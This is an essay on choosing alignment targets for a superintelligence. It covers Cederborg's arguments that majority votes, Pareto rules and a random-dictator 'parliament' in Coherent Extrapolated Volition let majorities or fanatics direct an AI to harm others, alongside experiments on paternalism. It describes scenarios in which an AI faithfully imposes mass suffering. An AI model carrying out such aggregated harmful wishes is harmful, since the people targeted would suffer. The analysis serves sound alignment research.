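Suppose Ben asks his chatbot for a satirical poem about the saint Cleo venerates. If he reads it alone, Cleo's only complaint is that she hates the thought of it. Counting that as harm would give her control over Ben's reading, as Hillinger and Lapham's argument gave the prude a say over what the lewd man read. If Ben pushes the poem under her door every morning, she has a much stronger complaint. The chatbot writes the same poem either way, and it may be unable to tell what he will do with it. A superintelligence might predict what he will do, but it would still need a rule about which of Cleo's complaints to count.

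That rule has to apply to all users, so it can't be set by tailoring the chatbot to each one. If people vote on the rule, their nosy preferences affect the outcome again, just as Ada's neighbours could use theirs in a vote on which matters are private.

Some effects on other people have no identifiable victim. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) conjectures that personalised models could form echo chambers around their users and reduce the diversity of opinion across society. This could repeat the pattern of the antibiotics example if each person prefers a chatbot that agrees with her, but everyone would prefer a society where all chatbots challenge their users to one where none do. A limit based on harm to particular people wouldn't prevent this, because no single flattering answer does noticeable harm to anyone else.

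## A 51 per cent majority with a mild wish to interfere

Chatbots need some limits that apply to everyone, and a vote is the obvious way to set them, but the outcome could be very bad if a powerful AI carried out the result. Thomas Cederborg's January 2025 essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a case in which 51 per cent of humanity form a solid majority, a group that agrees about everything. Its members think it would be "sort of nice", all else equal, if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, but they wouldn't give up much to get their way.

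The majority's favourite state of the world is one in which the minority suffers as much as possible. In a vote between that state and any other, 4.08 billion people prefer it and 3.92 billion don't, so it is the Condorcet winner. Any AI that picks the Condorcet winner must therefore bring it about.

A vote between two states records only which one each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose each member of the majority would gain 1 unit of satisfaction and each member of the minority would lose a million. The tally is 4.08 billion to 3.92 billion, and it would be the same if each minority member lost only half a unit.

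Cederborg considers a version of the Condorcet criterion, proposed by Scott Garrabrant, in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes. The risks a person will run to avoid something reveal how much she minds it, yet the result of this vote still doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. The victims would accept almost any gamble that gave them a chance of escape, but the majority's favourite lottery is the one that always produces its favourite outcome, and it beats every other lottery by 51 to 49.

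Adding up satisfaction instead of votes would protect the minority in this case, but the system would need a common scale for the satisfaction of eight billion people. One proposal rescales each person's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread across the options. Cederborg argues that this gives control to whoever has the most lopsided tastes. His example is Bob, who gives the highest score to one option and the lowest to all the rest.

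Suppose there are a trillion trillion options. Nearly all of Bob's numbers are the same, so the system has to multiply them by about a trillion to match everyone else's variance. For an ordinary person who finds half the options good and half bad, the gap between a good option and a bad one is 2 units. Eight billion such people can contribute at most 16 billion units against Bob's option, while he alone contributes a trillion for it. Someone like Bob would have a very unusual mind, but one such person would be enough to outweigh all the others.

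### What the majority would have to pay

The harms and risks that restrain majorities in ordinary politics would probably protect this minority. Suppose persecution carried a one in a thousand risk of a civil war in which each member of the majority would lose 10,000 units. The expected loss is 10 units and the gain is 1, so a majority that barely cares would drop the idea even if nobody changed their mind about the minority.

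If a superintelligence removed that risk, a gain of 1 unit would be enough reason to interfere. Cederborg points out that settling votes at random could restore some of the risk, because no majority would be certain to win. This majority would then back down at once, but the scheme gives the most hateful participants a bargaining advantage.

The example depends heavily on the majority being united. The 49 per cent would give almost anything to escape, and to reverse the vote they would have to win over slightly more than 1 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people. Most real majorities contain plenty of people who would take a large enough bribe, but Cederborg's contains none because its members agree about everything, including which offers to refuse.

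That makes the case unlikely as a forecast, but Cederborg thinks solid majorities may become more important when an AI works from extrapolated wishes, especially if many people turn out to value sharing the majority's values. Bribery wouldn't make the minority safe either. Once the 80 million had changed sides, the rest of the old majority could outbid the minority for them, or offer the minority's poorest members a place in a new majority. If people are free to change sides, majority rule may never produce a stable outcome.

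### Three pink houses

Majority rule can also produce unwelcome interference when there is no solid majority and nobody wishes anyone harm. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo now live in three separate houses on one street. Each would love a pink house but finds other people's pink houses slightly vulgar. Each gains 3 units if their own house is pink and loses 1 for each neighbour's pink house.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
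|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pink | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ada's white | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ada's and Ben's white | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| All three white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three houses start out pink. Somebody proposes painting Ada's house white, and Ben and Cleo vote for this because each goes from 1 to 2. The next proposal is to paint Ben's house white. Cleo goes from 2 to 3 and Ada goes from −2 to −1, so they outvote Ben. Ada and Ben then outvote Cleo to paint her house white, since each goes from −1 to 0. All three houses are now white, and everybody has 0 instead of the 1 they started with.

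Each neighbour gained 1 unit from each of the two votes they won and lost 3 units from the one they lost, so each is 1 unit worse off. If someone then proposes going back to three pink houses, everyone votes for it, so the collective ranking is a cycle of four states.

Each of the eight ways to colour the three houses loses a majority vote to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. Any colouring with at least one pink house loses to the same colouring with one pink house repainted white, because the other two neighbours each gain 1. The only colouring without a pink house is all white, and it loses to all pink by three votes to none.

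This street has no Condorcet winner, so a superintelligence told to pick one would have no instruction to follow. If it took the houses one at a time, it would paint them all white and stop, because two neighbours out of three want any given house to be white whatever colour the others are. If it asked people to compare colour schemes for the whole street, it could go round the cycle for ever, and whoever chose when to stop would determine the final colours.

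The superintelligence might instead use the method of Nash learning from human feedback and pick at random from a mixture that no other mixture beats. One such mixture gives three pink houses with probability 1/7, exactly one white house with probability 3/7, and exactly one pink house with probability 3/7, where the odd house is equally likely to be any neighbour's. This mixture never produces an all-white street, but each neighbour averages only 4/7 of a unit, and all three would rather have 1 for certain.

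Counting strength of feeling would leave the street pink, since each repainting takes 3 units from the owner and gives 2 to the neighbours. Letting each owner decide would also leave it pink, as would a filter that counted only what people want for themselves. Here personal liberty and the Pareto principle agree, and majority rule conflicts with both.

Liberty and the Pareto principle agree here only if the street is short. With five such people, an all-pink street gives each of them 3 − 4 = −1, and Sen's conflict arises again, as it does with the 102 mildly nosy people. On a street of any length with at least three residents, a majority wants to repaint any particular house.

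### How often people interfere when it is free

Both examples assume that people wish to interfere. Economists have measured how often they do, in experiments where one person can restrict another's choices at no cost to herself. These experiments resemble a world with a superintelligence in that the restriction always works and nobody has to enforce it.

*Free to fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) is a large American study whose results are summarised in *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences* (Urban, 2025). Its 14,000 participants could intervene in somebody else's choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble that might pay more or nothing. Some of the people choosing favoured the gamble because they had misunderstood the odds. Over 85 per cent of participants intervened when they could tell the person the true odds, and about a third did so when intervening meant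 removing the gamble.

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, notes that this design never let spectators do both. His own experiments varied how much the person choosing knew about a lottery. Giving that person full knowledge cut the rate of intervention by more than 60 per cent. If much interference is a response to other people's ignorance, a superintelligence could remove a good deal of it by explaining things well. But when interveners knew what the other person preferred, they gave that preference and their own about equal weight in deciding what to impose.

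Some people interfere even when nobody is mistaken about the facts. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) recruited 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne to decide which options a stranger would have. In one menu the stranger could have €15 in six months and nothing today, €2 today and €12 later, or €4 today and €2 later. The recruits, called choice architects, could remove up to two of the three. They could also leave everything available and send advice, so nobody had to remove an option to express an opinion. Their pay didn't depend on what they did.

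The architects removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, the middle one 11.6 per cent and the most patient one 5.1 per cent. The largest group, 44.9 per cent, set a minimum level of patience in at least one menu. Another 38.3 per cent never removed anything in the main part of the experiment. When architects did remove something, they said the smaller menu was better for the stranger in 65 per cent of cases and worse in about a quarter.

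Ambuehl and colleagues found that the architects who had chosen most patiently for themselves, in an online session some days earlier, also demanded the most patience from strangers. Among those who restricted at all, the most patient fifth allowed strangers to take about €1 less today than the least patient fifth did, in menus where the most anyone could take today was between €4 and €6. If the architects had been trying to save strangers from weaknesses they knew in themselves, as a smoker might by supporting a ban on cigarettes, the least patient should have been the strictest.

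The architects also assumed that other people were like them. The least patient architects expected strangers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient expected. This affected how well they understood their own restrictions. Among architects who restricted others' choices, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their rules would constrain, compared with 9.0 per cent of the least patient quarter. Someone who thinks hardly anyone wants an option will see little harm in removing it.

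They did pay some attention to the stranger, giving more freedom to an impatient person who said he was happy that way than to one who said he often regretted his decisions. In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) ran a similar experiment with 600 choice architects, representative of the American population, and told each whether the stranger was among the people most or least like her in the traits she considered central to her identity, such as religion or political affiliation. The architects restricted similar and dissimilar strangers about equally often, but they relied more on what they thought the person wanted when the stranger was similar, and more on their own tastes when he was not. They were also less likely to say that restricting a dissimilar person benefited that person.

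This is discouraging for a vote of all humanity, where nearly everyone affected by a person's nosy preferences is a stranger to her and most are very unlike her.

### Two people deciding together

*Groups Are More Libertarian than Individuals* (Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people have to agree on whether to interfere. Another 303 choice architects, mostly students, first decided alone. Then 111 of them decided alone again, while the other 192 formed pairs, talked in an online chat and had to enter the same decision before they could go on.

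One decision was a choice between money today and money later, like the one in the earlier experiment. The other was how a stranger would divide money between himself and a charity that funds projects to cut carbon emissions. Over both decisions, individuals removed at least one option 51 per cent of the time, and pairs did so 26 per cent of the time.

| | Individuals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Money now or later | 40% | 11% |
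| Money for oneself or for the climate | 62% | 41% |

Doerrenberg and colleagues found that pairs weren't just avoiding the effort of agreeing on a restriction, because they went to the trouble of agreeing on advice instead. In the choice between money now and later, 62.5 per cent of pairs advised against something without removing any option, compared with 39.6 per cent of individuals. Discussion didn't seem to change people's minds either, because the first proposal in the chat was already much less restrictive than what people had done alone. Even when both partners had restricted the stranger on their own, the pair restricted him only 68 per cent of the time.

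A further experiment suggests that embarrassment is part of the explanation. When people decided alone and in private, 69 per cent removed at least one option, compared with 56 per cent when they knew they would have to announce their decision to the others in the room. The difference was clear for the climate decision but too small to be sure of for the choice between money now and money later. Doerrenberg and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to value autonomy, though people may also think harder when watched.

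This doesn't show that majorities leave people alone, because the pairs had to talk to each other and agree, and a global ballot requires neither. Someone who votes in secret on a stranger's life, or whose wishes a superintelligence reads without asking her, is in much the same position as the individuals in these experiments. The gap between individuals and pairs fits what Goodin observed about public meetings.

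### From a few euros to a superintelligence

The experiments are somewhat reassuring about Cederborg's majority. Ambuehl and colleagues let each choice architect raise or lower another stranger's payment by €1, at no cost to herself. This comes close to testing whether people would find it sort of nice to hurt somebody. Of the 303 architects, 86.3 per cent raised the payment and only nine lowered it. Three per cent of humanity would still be 240 million people, but that is far from a majority.

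A majority vote on each option separately would also have left the strangers free to choose any of them. In the main part of the Cologne experiment, at most 38.9 per cent of the architects removed any one option. When Doerrenberg and colleagues' architects first decided alone, the highest share removing an option was 41.6 per cent, for keeping €9 and giving the climate charity nothing.

The answer changed when Ambuehl and colleagues made the architects pick a single option for the stranger. The options they picked paid an average of about €0.87 today. Every option that paid anything today paid at least €2, so more than half of the picks must have been the most patient option, which paid nothing today. The architects who never removed an option picked much the same ones for strangers as the others did. The two groups had similar opinions about what was good for a stranger but differed in whether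 they were willing to impose them.

A superintelligence that learned only which outcomes people preferred for strangers could therefore conclude that a majority wanted everyone to wait for the €15. In the similar choice that Doerrenberg and colleagues offered, 30 per cent of those choosing for themselves put some other option first. The system would override these people on behalf of a majority that had voted against removing the other options. It could avoid this by asking people to rank full descriptions of the outcomes, including whether the stranger chose the outcome or somebody chose it for him. The rankings would then reflect people's reluctance to impose as well as their opinion of what is best for the stranger.

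We don't know how much this tells us about real demands on a superintelligence. The stakes were a few euros, and the Cologne participants restricted one stranger once, which is very different from settling how billions of people live. People might take more care over a decision that large, or less if it felt too abstract. The experimenters also chose money and patience partly to keep other motives out. No participant thought taking €4 today was sinful, whereas the wishes that have done most damage to other people's private lives have concerned religion and sex. Nosy preferences include much more than paternalism, and economists have written about them under that name, as Dave and Dodds (2012) did in *Nosy Preferences, Benevolence, and Efficiency*.

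There is some evidence that the laboratory behaviour carries over to views on policy. Ambuehl and colleagues asked the same people about taxes on unhealthy products and limits on high-interest loans in a neighbouring country, where the policies wouldn't affect them. Those who had restricted strangers in the experiment were more likely to support these policies. Lighter drinkers were keener on raising alcohol taxes there, which fits the same pattern of wanting others to follow one's own habits. But these are moderate policies with respectable arguments behind them, so we can infer little from this support about what people would ask for if a ban cost nothing and nobody could evade it.

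Doerrenberg and colleagues also found that whether a person restricted the stranger's choice between money now and money later barely predicted whether she restricted his choice about the climate. When everyone decided alone, 17 per cent interfered in both decisions, 36 per cent only in the climate decision, 15 per cent only in the money decision and 32 per cent in neither. If people are as inconsistent about more important matters, the street with the pink houses would be the more realistic of the two examples. The majorities in favour of interfering would consist of different people on each question, and most people would sooner or later be on the losing side.

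## A few fanatics in a parliament of all humanity

If most people would eventually lose a vote about their own lives, a cautious designer might allow a superintelligence to make only Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by their own preferences. A majority could then never repaint Ada's bedroom against her will. The rule would also seem to leave the superintelligence plenty to do, since it could presumably cure diseases and create wealth without taking anything from anyone.

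### Nothing left to do

Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the rule permits nothing, because in a group of billions, any action a powerful AI could take will make things worse for someone, and so will inaction.

This happens because people have nosy preferences. Suppose Ada has a painful illness and the system can cure her without taking anything from anyone else. If everyone cared only about their own lives, nobody would object. But if Silas believes that the illness is a punishment she has earned, he prefers that she stay ill. The system could try to compensate him, and someone who merely envied Ada would probably accept a new car. But if Silas thinks it wicked to sell his consent, he will refuse any offer, and the rule gives him a veto.

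Two such people can block every change except those nobody cares about. Suppose Silas thinks that everyone outside his church deserves to suffer, and Martha thinks that everyone inside it does. Silas objects to anything that improves an outsider's life, and Martha objects to anything that improves a member's. If a change harms someone, that person objects.

Whether the system may do nothing depends on what its options are compared with. If they are compared with its own inaction, inaction is always allowed, and the system ends up doing nothing. If they are compared with a world in which nobody built the system, even inaction can be forbidden. Silas may be outraged that something with the power to punish the wicked exists and doesn't use it. The rule then forbids every option, including inaction, which is why Cederborg doesn't consider it a coherent proposal.

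If the designers ignored nosy preferences when working out who is worse off, Silas would have no valid complaint about Ada's recovery, and the cure would go ahead. But this is Dworkin's filter again, which discards decent objections along with cruel ones.

### A parliament that expects a lottery

If somebody objects to everything, people need a way to compromise. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky contributed to, describes one version of Coherent Extrapolated Volition that borrows a procedure from moral philosophy. Each person has a delegate who represents what she would want on reflection, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do.

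The procedure was meant for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) described the idea, which he had been working on with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. Suppose she gives 90 per cent to egoism, the view that she should please herself, and 10 per cent to utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates give way on most things in return for what matters most to them, so she might live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on preventing human extinction.

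Under ordinary voting, 51 per cent of the delegates would have absolute power and no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the result were a lottery, in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. In fact the parliament takes whichever option gets the most votes, without the delegates knowing.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop this into a fuller proposal. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. The other 60 object to the pie, some because pigs suffer and some because they believe eating pork is always wrong, and 10 of them also object to the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which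 few delegates would rank first but none strongly opposes.

A lottery over votes resembles drawing one participant at random and letting her decide everything. Newberry and Ord dislike the name "Random Dictator" for their version, because the delegates bargain beforehand and the winning vote may be for a compromise. But each delegate expects the lottery if bargaining fails, so she will accept only deals that look better to her than this random-dictator baseline.

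The lottery gives small groups some protection. Arbital's example is animal-rights activists, who shouldn't need to seize control of the system to protect animals. Suppose they are 2 per cent of humanity, and the value of a future to the other 98 per cent runs from 0 for nothing at all to 1 for the best future they could have. If the activists won the lottery, they would turn the whole future into animal sanctuaries, which we can suppose is worth 0 to the others. Without a deal, the others can expect 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. If giving up animal farming lowers the value of their best future by 0.01, they would accept a deal in which they give it up and the activists vote with them, because that guarantees them 0.99.

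The activists could obtain at most 0.02 in this way, which matches their share of the population, and a larger minority could obtain more. The baseline also prevents Cederborg's 51 per cent majority from being certain of winning.

### What the fanatics can ask for

The animal activists' favourite future is useless to everyone else, but it isn't terrible. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg considers a minority whose favourite future is terrible. A tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as it can. The fanatics aren't bluffing to get something else, but they would trade a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

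The fanatics' delegates think that even a few votes for the maximum punishment give it some chance of winning, so they will cast those votes unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates think so too, and they can remove that chance only by agreeing to a deal in which nearly everyone, fanatics included, votes for the lesser punishment. If the heretics fear a small risk of the maximum punishment more than the certainty of the lesser one, this is the best deal their delegates can get them. The lesser punishment then wins by an enormous margin, even though hardly anyone wants it.

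Cederborg gives a deliberately extreme example of a lesser punishment. For each heretic, the AI creates a thousand trillion minds, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible. It then treats these minds in the worst way the heretic can comprehend, for a thousand trillion years as they experience time. The argument requires only that a clever AI could think of something far worse.

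Yudkowsky made the point with less extreme numbers in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people would like to create hell for everyone but themselves, and that, compared with nothing, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. On the scale used for the activists, the other 99 per cent value heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. The lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. This is slightly below 0, so they would prefer no future at all to the lottery.

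More generally, if a share p of people are fanatics and hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − p) − p × h to everyone else. This value is zero when h equals (1 − p)/p, which is 99 if one person in a hundred is a fanatic and 999 if one in a thousand is.

| Share of fanatics | Hell 10 times as bad | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 | −99.01 |
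| 1 in 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 | −9.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9989 | 0.9899 | 0.8999 | −0.0001 |

Each number is the worst deal that the others would accept to avoid the lottery. If fanatics are ten times rarer but hell is ten times worse, the number stays roughly the same. Where it is about −9, the others would vote for a future nine times as bad as heaven is good, an example of Cederborg's lesser punishment. Even where the number is well above zero, the fanatics have far more power than their share of the vote. If one person in a thousand is a fanatic and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the others would give up about a tenth of the future.

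Cederborg makes the same point with one man, Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. Bill gets more power the more harm he wants the AI to inflict, because if he wanted only a minor harm, he could ask only for something minor in return for giving it up.

This gets worse if everyone else is kind. A heretic who loves his children, or strangers, fears their torment as well as his own, so he will give up more to prevent it than a completely selfish heretic would.

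### What the fanatics would accept

The table shows only what the others would give up, but what the fanatics get also depends on what they would accept. In Yudkowsky's example, the lottery gives them only a 1 per cent chance of hell for everyone else. Suppose a fanatic values that hell at 1, heaven for the others at 0 and control of the whole future, without hurting anyone, at 0.5. If the value of control is proportional to the share of the future he gets, he would settle for 2 per cent of it. The others would give up all of it. A deal could fall anywhere in between, and Newberry and Ord say that they have not fully formalised their proposal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, approach the parliament through bargaining theory, which studies how such gains might be divided. When Yudkowsky concludes that the fanatics "can steal the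 entire future", he is therefore describing the most they could get.

A fanatic whose preferences were the exact reverse of everyone else's could not strike a deal with them, because anything that made them better off than the lottery would make him worse off. The others would vote for heaven, and heaven would win with 99 per cent of the votes. The dangerous fanatics are those who would settle for less than the worst outcome. Cederborg's would, because they prefer a guaranteed lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum.

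With 99 per cent of the votes, the others would also win if they refused to bargain, because the parliament doesn't really hold a lottery. They give up the future to avoid a risk that doesn't exist, because the designers have deceived their delegates. Newberry and Ord admit that the delegates in a real parliament would notice the deception, but say that we can stipulate ignorance in an imaginary one. This is awkward for Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which is supposed to work out what people would want if they knew more. Telling the delegates the truth wouldn't fix the proposal, because 51 per cent of them could then ignore the other 49. Holding a real lottery would make the delegates' fear reasonable, but then any failure to reach a deal would leave a real 1 per cent chance of hell.

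### Whether the numbers can be that bad

One reply is that an ideal system should never reward threats. That would help against a blackmailer, who threatens harm only to get a concession and has no reason to carry out the threat if nobody will give in. But Yudkowsky's note is explicitly about people who genuinely prefer the harm. The fanatics would vote for hell even if they had nobody to bargain with, so a rule against rewarding threats wouldn't apply to them.

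Another reply is that there may be a limit to how bad anything can be for a person. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell calls the opposing view Negative Fanaticism. On this view, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some larger finite loss is so bad that you should accept the first loss for certain to avoid that probability of the second. Cederborg's version of the argument depends on something like this, because his fanatics can be very few and the AI makes up for their small number by inventing worse punishments.

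If there is a floor on how bad an outcome can be for anyone, the rarity of fanatics does protect other people. With a floor of −100 and one fanatic in every million people, the fanatics could obtain at most about 0.01 per cent of the future, however inventive the AI was. Cederborg's lesser punishment would also have to be much milder. If 1 per cent of people were fanatics, the others would refuse any deal worth less than −0.01 to them, so they would never vote for anything close to the floor. But a floor of −100 doesn't help in Yudkowsky's example, because −100 was his figure for hell.

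It's also unclear whether people's preferences have a floor. If someone who cares about strangers had one, there would be a point at which it hardly mattered to her whether the AI tortured another million of them. Some people may be like that, but if others aren't, the designers could give them a floor only by overriding what they want. The system would then be protecting them by giving the worst outcomes less weight than they do.

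Fanatics may be too rare for any of this to matter. If one person in a hundred is a fanatic, there are 80 million of them, and if one in ten thousand is, there are 800,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Cederborg calls the view that heretics deserve eternal torture common, but believing that God will punish the wicked is different from wanting a machine to do it, and many believers would leave the punishment to God. Fewer still might want it after reflection, though the evidence on that is indirect. Even a small number of fanatics could matter if the punishments they want are severe enough, and AI will become more able to devise such punishments as it improves, even though the number of fanatics probably won't grow much.

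A more hopeful objection is that hell might not be much worse than heaven is good. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, but a superintelligence could design minds whose best experiences were as good as their worst were bad. If h is 1, the lottery in Yudkowsky's example is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the fanatics can ask for at most 2 per cent of the future. That is still twice their share of the population, but too little to count as theft of the future.

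The delegates, however, speak for people who are alive now and have the minds that evolution gave them, so they would fear hell as much as those people do. The parliament could vote to redesign everybody, but the vote would be held under the same lottery, with the same fanatics. A fanatic who won could order minds capable of extraordinary suffering and very little joy, rather than balanced ones, and anyone who cared about such minds would make concessions to prevent their creation.

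### Theories don't hate each other

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's argument, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that nobody who might fail to notice such a problem, possibly including himself, can be trusted to implement Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and that people with ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try. According to Cederborg, the parliament had been part of the Arbital page since 2016. Yudkowsky's note doesn't withdraw the aim of doing what people would want on reflection or provide a replacement for the parliament's rules.

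The problem is easy to miss because the procedure works much better for its original purpose. Newberry and Ord claim that it is arguably less vulnerable to fanaticism than adding up the stakes each theory assigns. If Kira thought it very slightly possible that killing an insect was as bad as killing a person, adding up the stakes could let that one theory determine her choices. In a parliament, the theory would have very few delegates, and it wouldn't get more by ranking every issue as highly important.

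But a delegate can also gain influence through what the other delegates have at stake if he wins. This hardly matters in Kira's parliament. The delegates who oppose pork want her not to eat it, but they don't want anything bad to happen to the delegates who favour pork pie, and it's hard to say what that would mean. Human beings, however, are both the voters and much of what the vote is about. Cederborg grants that a moral theory could in principle demand that the AI hurt a rival theory as much as possible, and that such a theory would dominate Bostrom's parliament. He thinks it would be very surprising if any theory that somebody takes seriously demanded this, but that among billions of people some are certain to want others hurt.

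Kira also controls who gets into her parliament. She gives no delegates to a theory she finds absurd or monstrous, which excludes it before any bargaining starts. A parliament of all humanity deliberately gives everyone a delegate, and excluding the fanatics would mean making the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky didn't want the designers to make.

Changing the rules of the parliament brings back older problems. Without the lottery, a narrow majority has absolute power again. If the parliament kept the lottery but let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, nobody could vote to give the heretics the maximum punishment. But because of Silas and Martha, the delegates would then have nothing to vote for.

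The designers could instead decide that the AI does nothing if the delegates don't agree. The fanatics could then no longer use the prospect of hell to get their way. But if agreement has to be unanimous, any delegate can block any deal, and in Yudkowsky's example doing nothing is worth 0 to the others, hardly more than the −0.01 they expected from the lottery. One stubborn delegate could therefore ask for almost as much as the fanatics did. If a majority is enough, it can decide what happens to everyone else. Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over which wishes concerning her the delegates may bring into the parliament.

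## Letting each person decide which wishes about her count

Fanatics gain so much power in a parliament of all humanity because their delegates can bring in wishes about what should happen to everyone else. Cederborg's remedy is to screen those wishes before the bargaining starts. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines an ordinary man called Steve, who has no special influence over the AI. If a preference is about Steve, the AI takes it into account only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

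- The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking the preference into account.

The AI applies the same rule to everybody whose preferences it combines, so Steve gets no special treatment. Cederborg presents the rule as an outline for many possible designs, which could define "about", "well-being" and "approve" differently.

Cederborg's rule and Dworkin's filter exclude different wishes. Dworkin's filter discards the abolitionists' wish to free the slaves, along with everything else that people want for others. Cederborg's rule keeps that wish, because the abolitionists are concerned for the slaves and the slaves would approve anyway. But if Angelina wants to marry Edwin for her own sake, Dworkin's filter counts her wish in full, while Cederborg's rule treats it as a wish about Edwin and lets him refuse to have it counted.

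### Five people, cake and spanking

A reviewer of Cederborg's essay suggested that the argument would be clearer with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose the other four would each choose to share the cake, an outcome each of the four values at 1. The sadist would choose to spank the four, which each of them values at −10. Under the random-dictator baseline, the expected value for each of the four is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. They would therefore let the sadist have all the cake and spank them less hard, as long as they valued that outcome above −1.2.

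Under Cederborg's rule, the sadist's delegate can't bring the wish to spank people into the bargaining. The worst the sadist can do if the lottery picks him is eat the whole cake, an outcome worth 0 to the others. The lottery is now worth 0.8 to each of them, so he can demand at most a fifth of what the cake is worth to them. If one of the four enjoys being spanked, that man can approve, and the sadist's wish then counts only where it concerns that man.

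In Yudkowsky's example, one person in a hundred is a fanatic who wants hell for everyone else. That wish also doesn't count, because the others don't approve of it and the fanatics aren't concerned for them. If the fanatics can ask only to control the future, and not to hurt anyone, the lottery is worth 0.99 to the others instead of −0.01. The fanatics can then get about 1 per cent of the future, which matches their share of the population. Similarly, Silas can no longer veto Ada's cure on the grounds that she deserves her illness.

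Cederborg wants people to have this influence when the AI adopts its preferences, because he thinks it is very hard to protect someone from a clever AI that already wants to hurt them. A ban on torture, like any output filter, would leave that motive in place, so the aim is to keep the AI from adopting it.

### The two readers

The prude and the lewd man both prefer the prude reading *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to the lewd man reading it. If neither approves of the other's wish about him and neither wish counts as concern, only what each wants for himself remains. The prude would rather not read the book and the lewd man would like to, so the lewd man gets it and there is no loop.

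Sen's theorem still holds. Both men would still rather that the prude read the book, so the outcome satisfies the Pareto principle only because the principle no longer covers everything they want. Cederborg directed a commenter to Sen's paradox as related reading, and noted that nosy preferences might or might not match the preferences the commenter wanted to exclude.

The result changes if the prude's wish counts. He thinks the lewd man is gullible and wants to protect him from Lawrence, which could pass as concern for the lewd man's well-being. The lewd man's pleasure at the thought of the prude struggling through the book couldn't pass as concern for the prude, so the unanimous preference still disappears. But the prude's concern now conflicts with the lewd man's own wish to read the book. Cederborg's rule determines which wishes count without making anyone decisive, so in a world with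 a thousand equally concerned prudes, the lewd man may never get to read it.

The men could also make a deal to approve each other's wishes. Both wishes would then count, and the prude would read the book, as he would under the contract they might sign.

In the marriage case, Angelina can refuse Edwin's jealous wish because it is about her, and the judge welcomes her wish to marry him. She marries the judge, as she does under Sen's remedy, but Cederborg's remedy doesn't require Edwin to hold back his jealousy voluntarily, as Sen's does.

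### Why any design might need such a rule

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* turns the rule into a general test, under which an acceptable AI must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her it adopts. Cederborg calls this necessary for basic safety but far from sufficient. Steve is one of billions, so unless the design specifically gives him this influence, other people will decide the AI's goals for him. A clever AI will be good at achieving those goals, whatever constraints it works under.

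Cederborg argues that no AI that simply does what a group wants can pass the test. His example is Dave, who cracks his knuckles. Everyone else would like Dave to stop being someone who enjoys this. Dave and the others agree about everything else, feel equally strongly about the knuckles, and have no views about autonomy. The AI can change Dave's tastes without side effects. If it does what the group wants, it changes him, but if it gives him influence over which wishes about him count, it leaves him alone. A superintelligence that follows Cederborg's rule still gets its goals from people's preferences, but it has to disregard what nearly everybody wants for Dave.

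Cederborg doesn't see this as a loss. He compares a group to a man, Gregg, who wants to upload his mind to a computer and let his body die. Granting Gregg's wish would kill all his cells, but that wouldn't mean the AI had misunderstood him. Similarly, an AI might serve a group faithfully and be terrible for its members. The comparison helps show that harm to individuals need not come from a technical mistake. It is weaker as a reason to expect harm because, unlike cells, a group's members have wishes, and the group's wishes come from theirs.

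Cederborg also claims that, without this influence, Steve has no reason to think the AI will want to help him rather than hurt him. This seems too strong, because most people in the Cologne experiment chose to raise a stranger's payment when it cost them nothing. If an AI added up wishes like these, Steve could expect it to be mostly kind. The parliament is far more dangerous because it gives the most power to people who want the worst for others. So how much Steve needs the protection depends on how the system combines wishes.

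The history of the parliament is a better argument for the test, because the proposal was fairly popular for years before anyone noticed what a few fanatics could do in it. Cederborg concludes that the fact that nobody can think of a disaster a new design would cause is little evidence that the design is safe.

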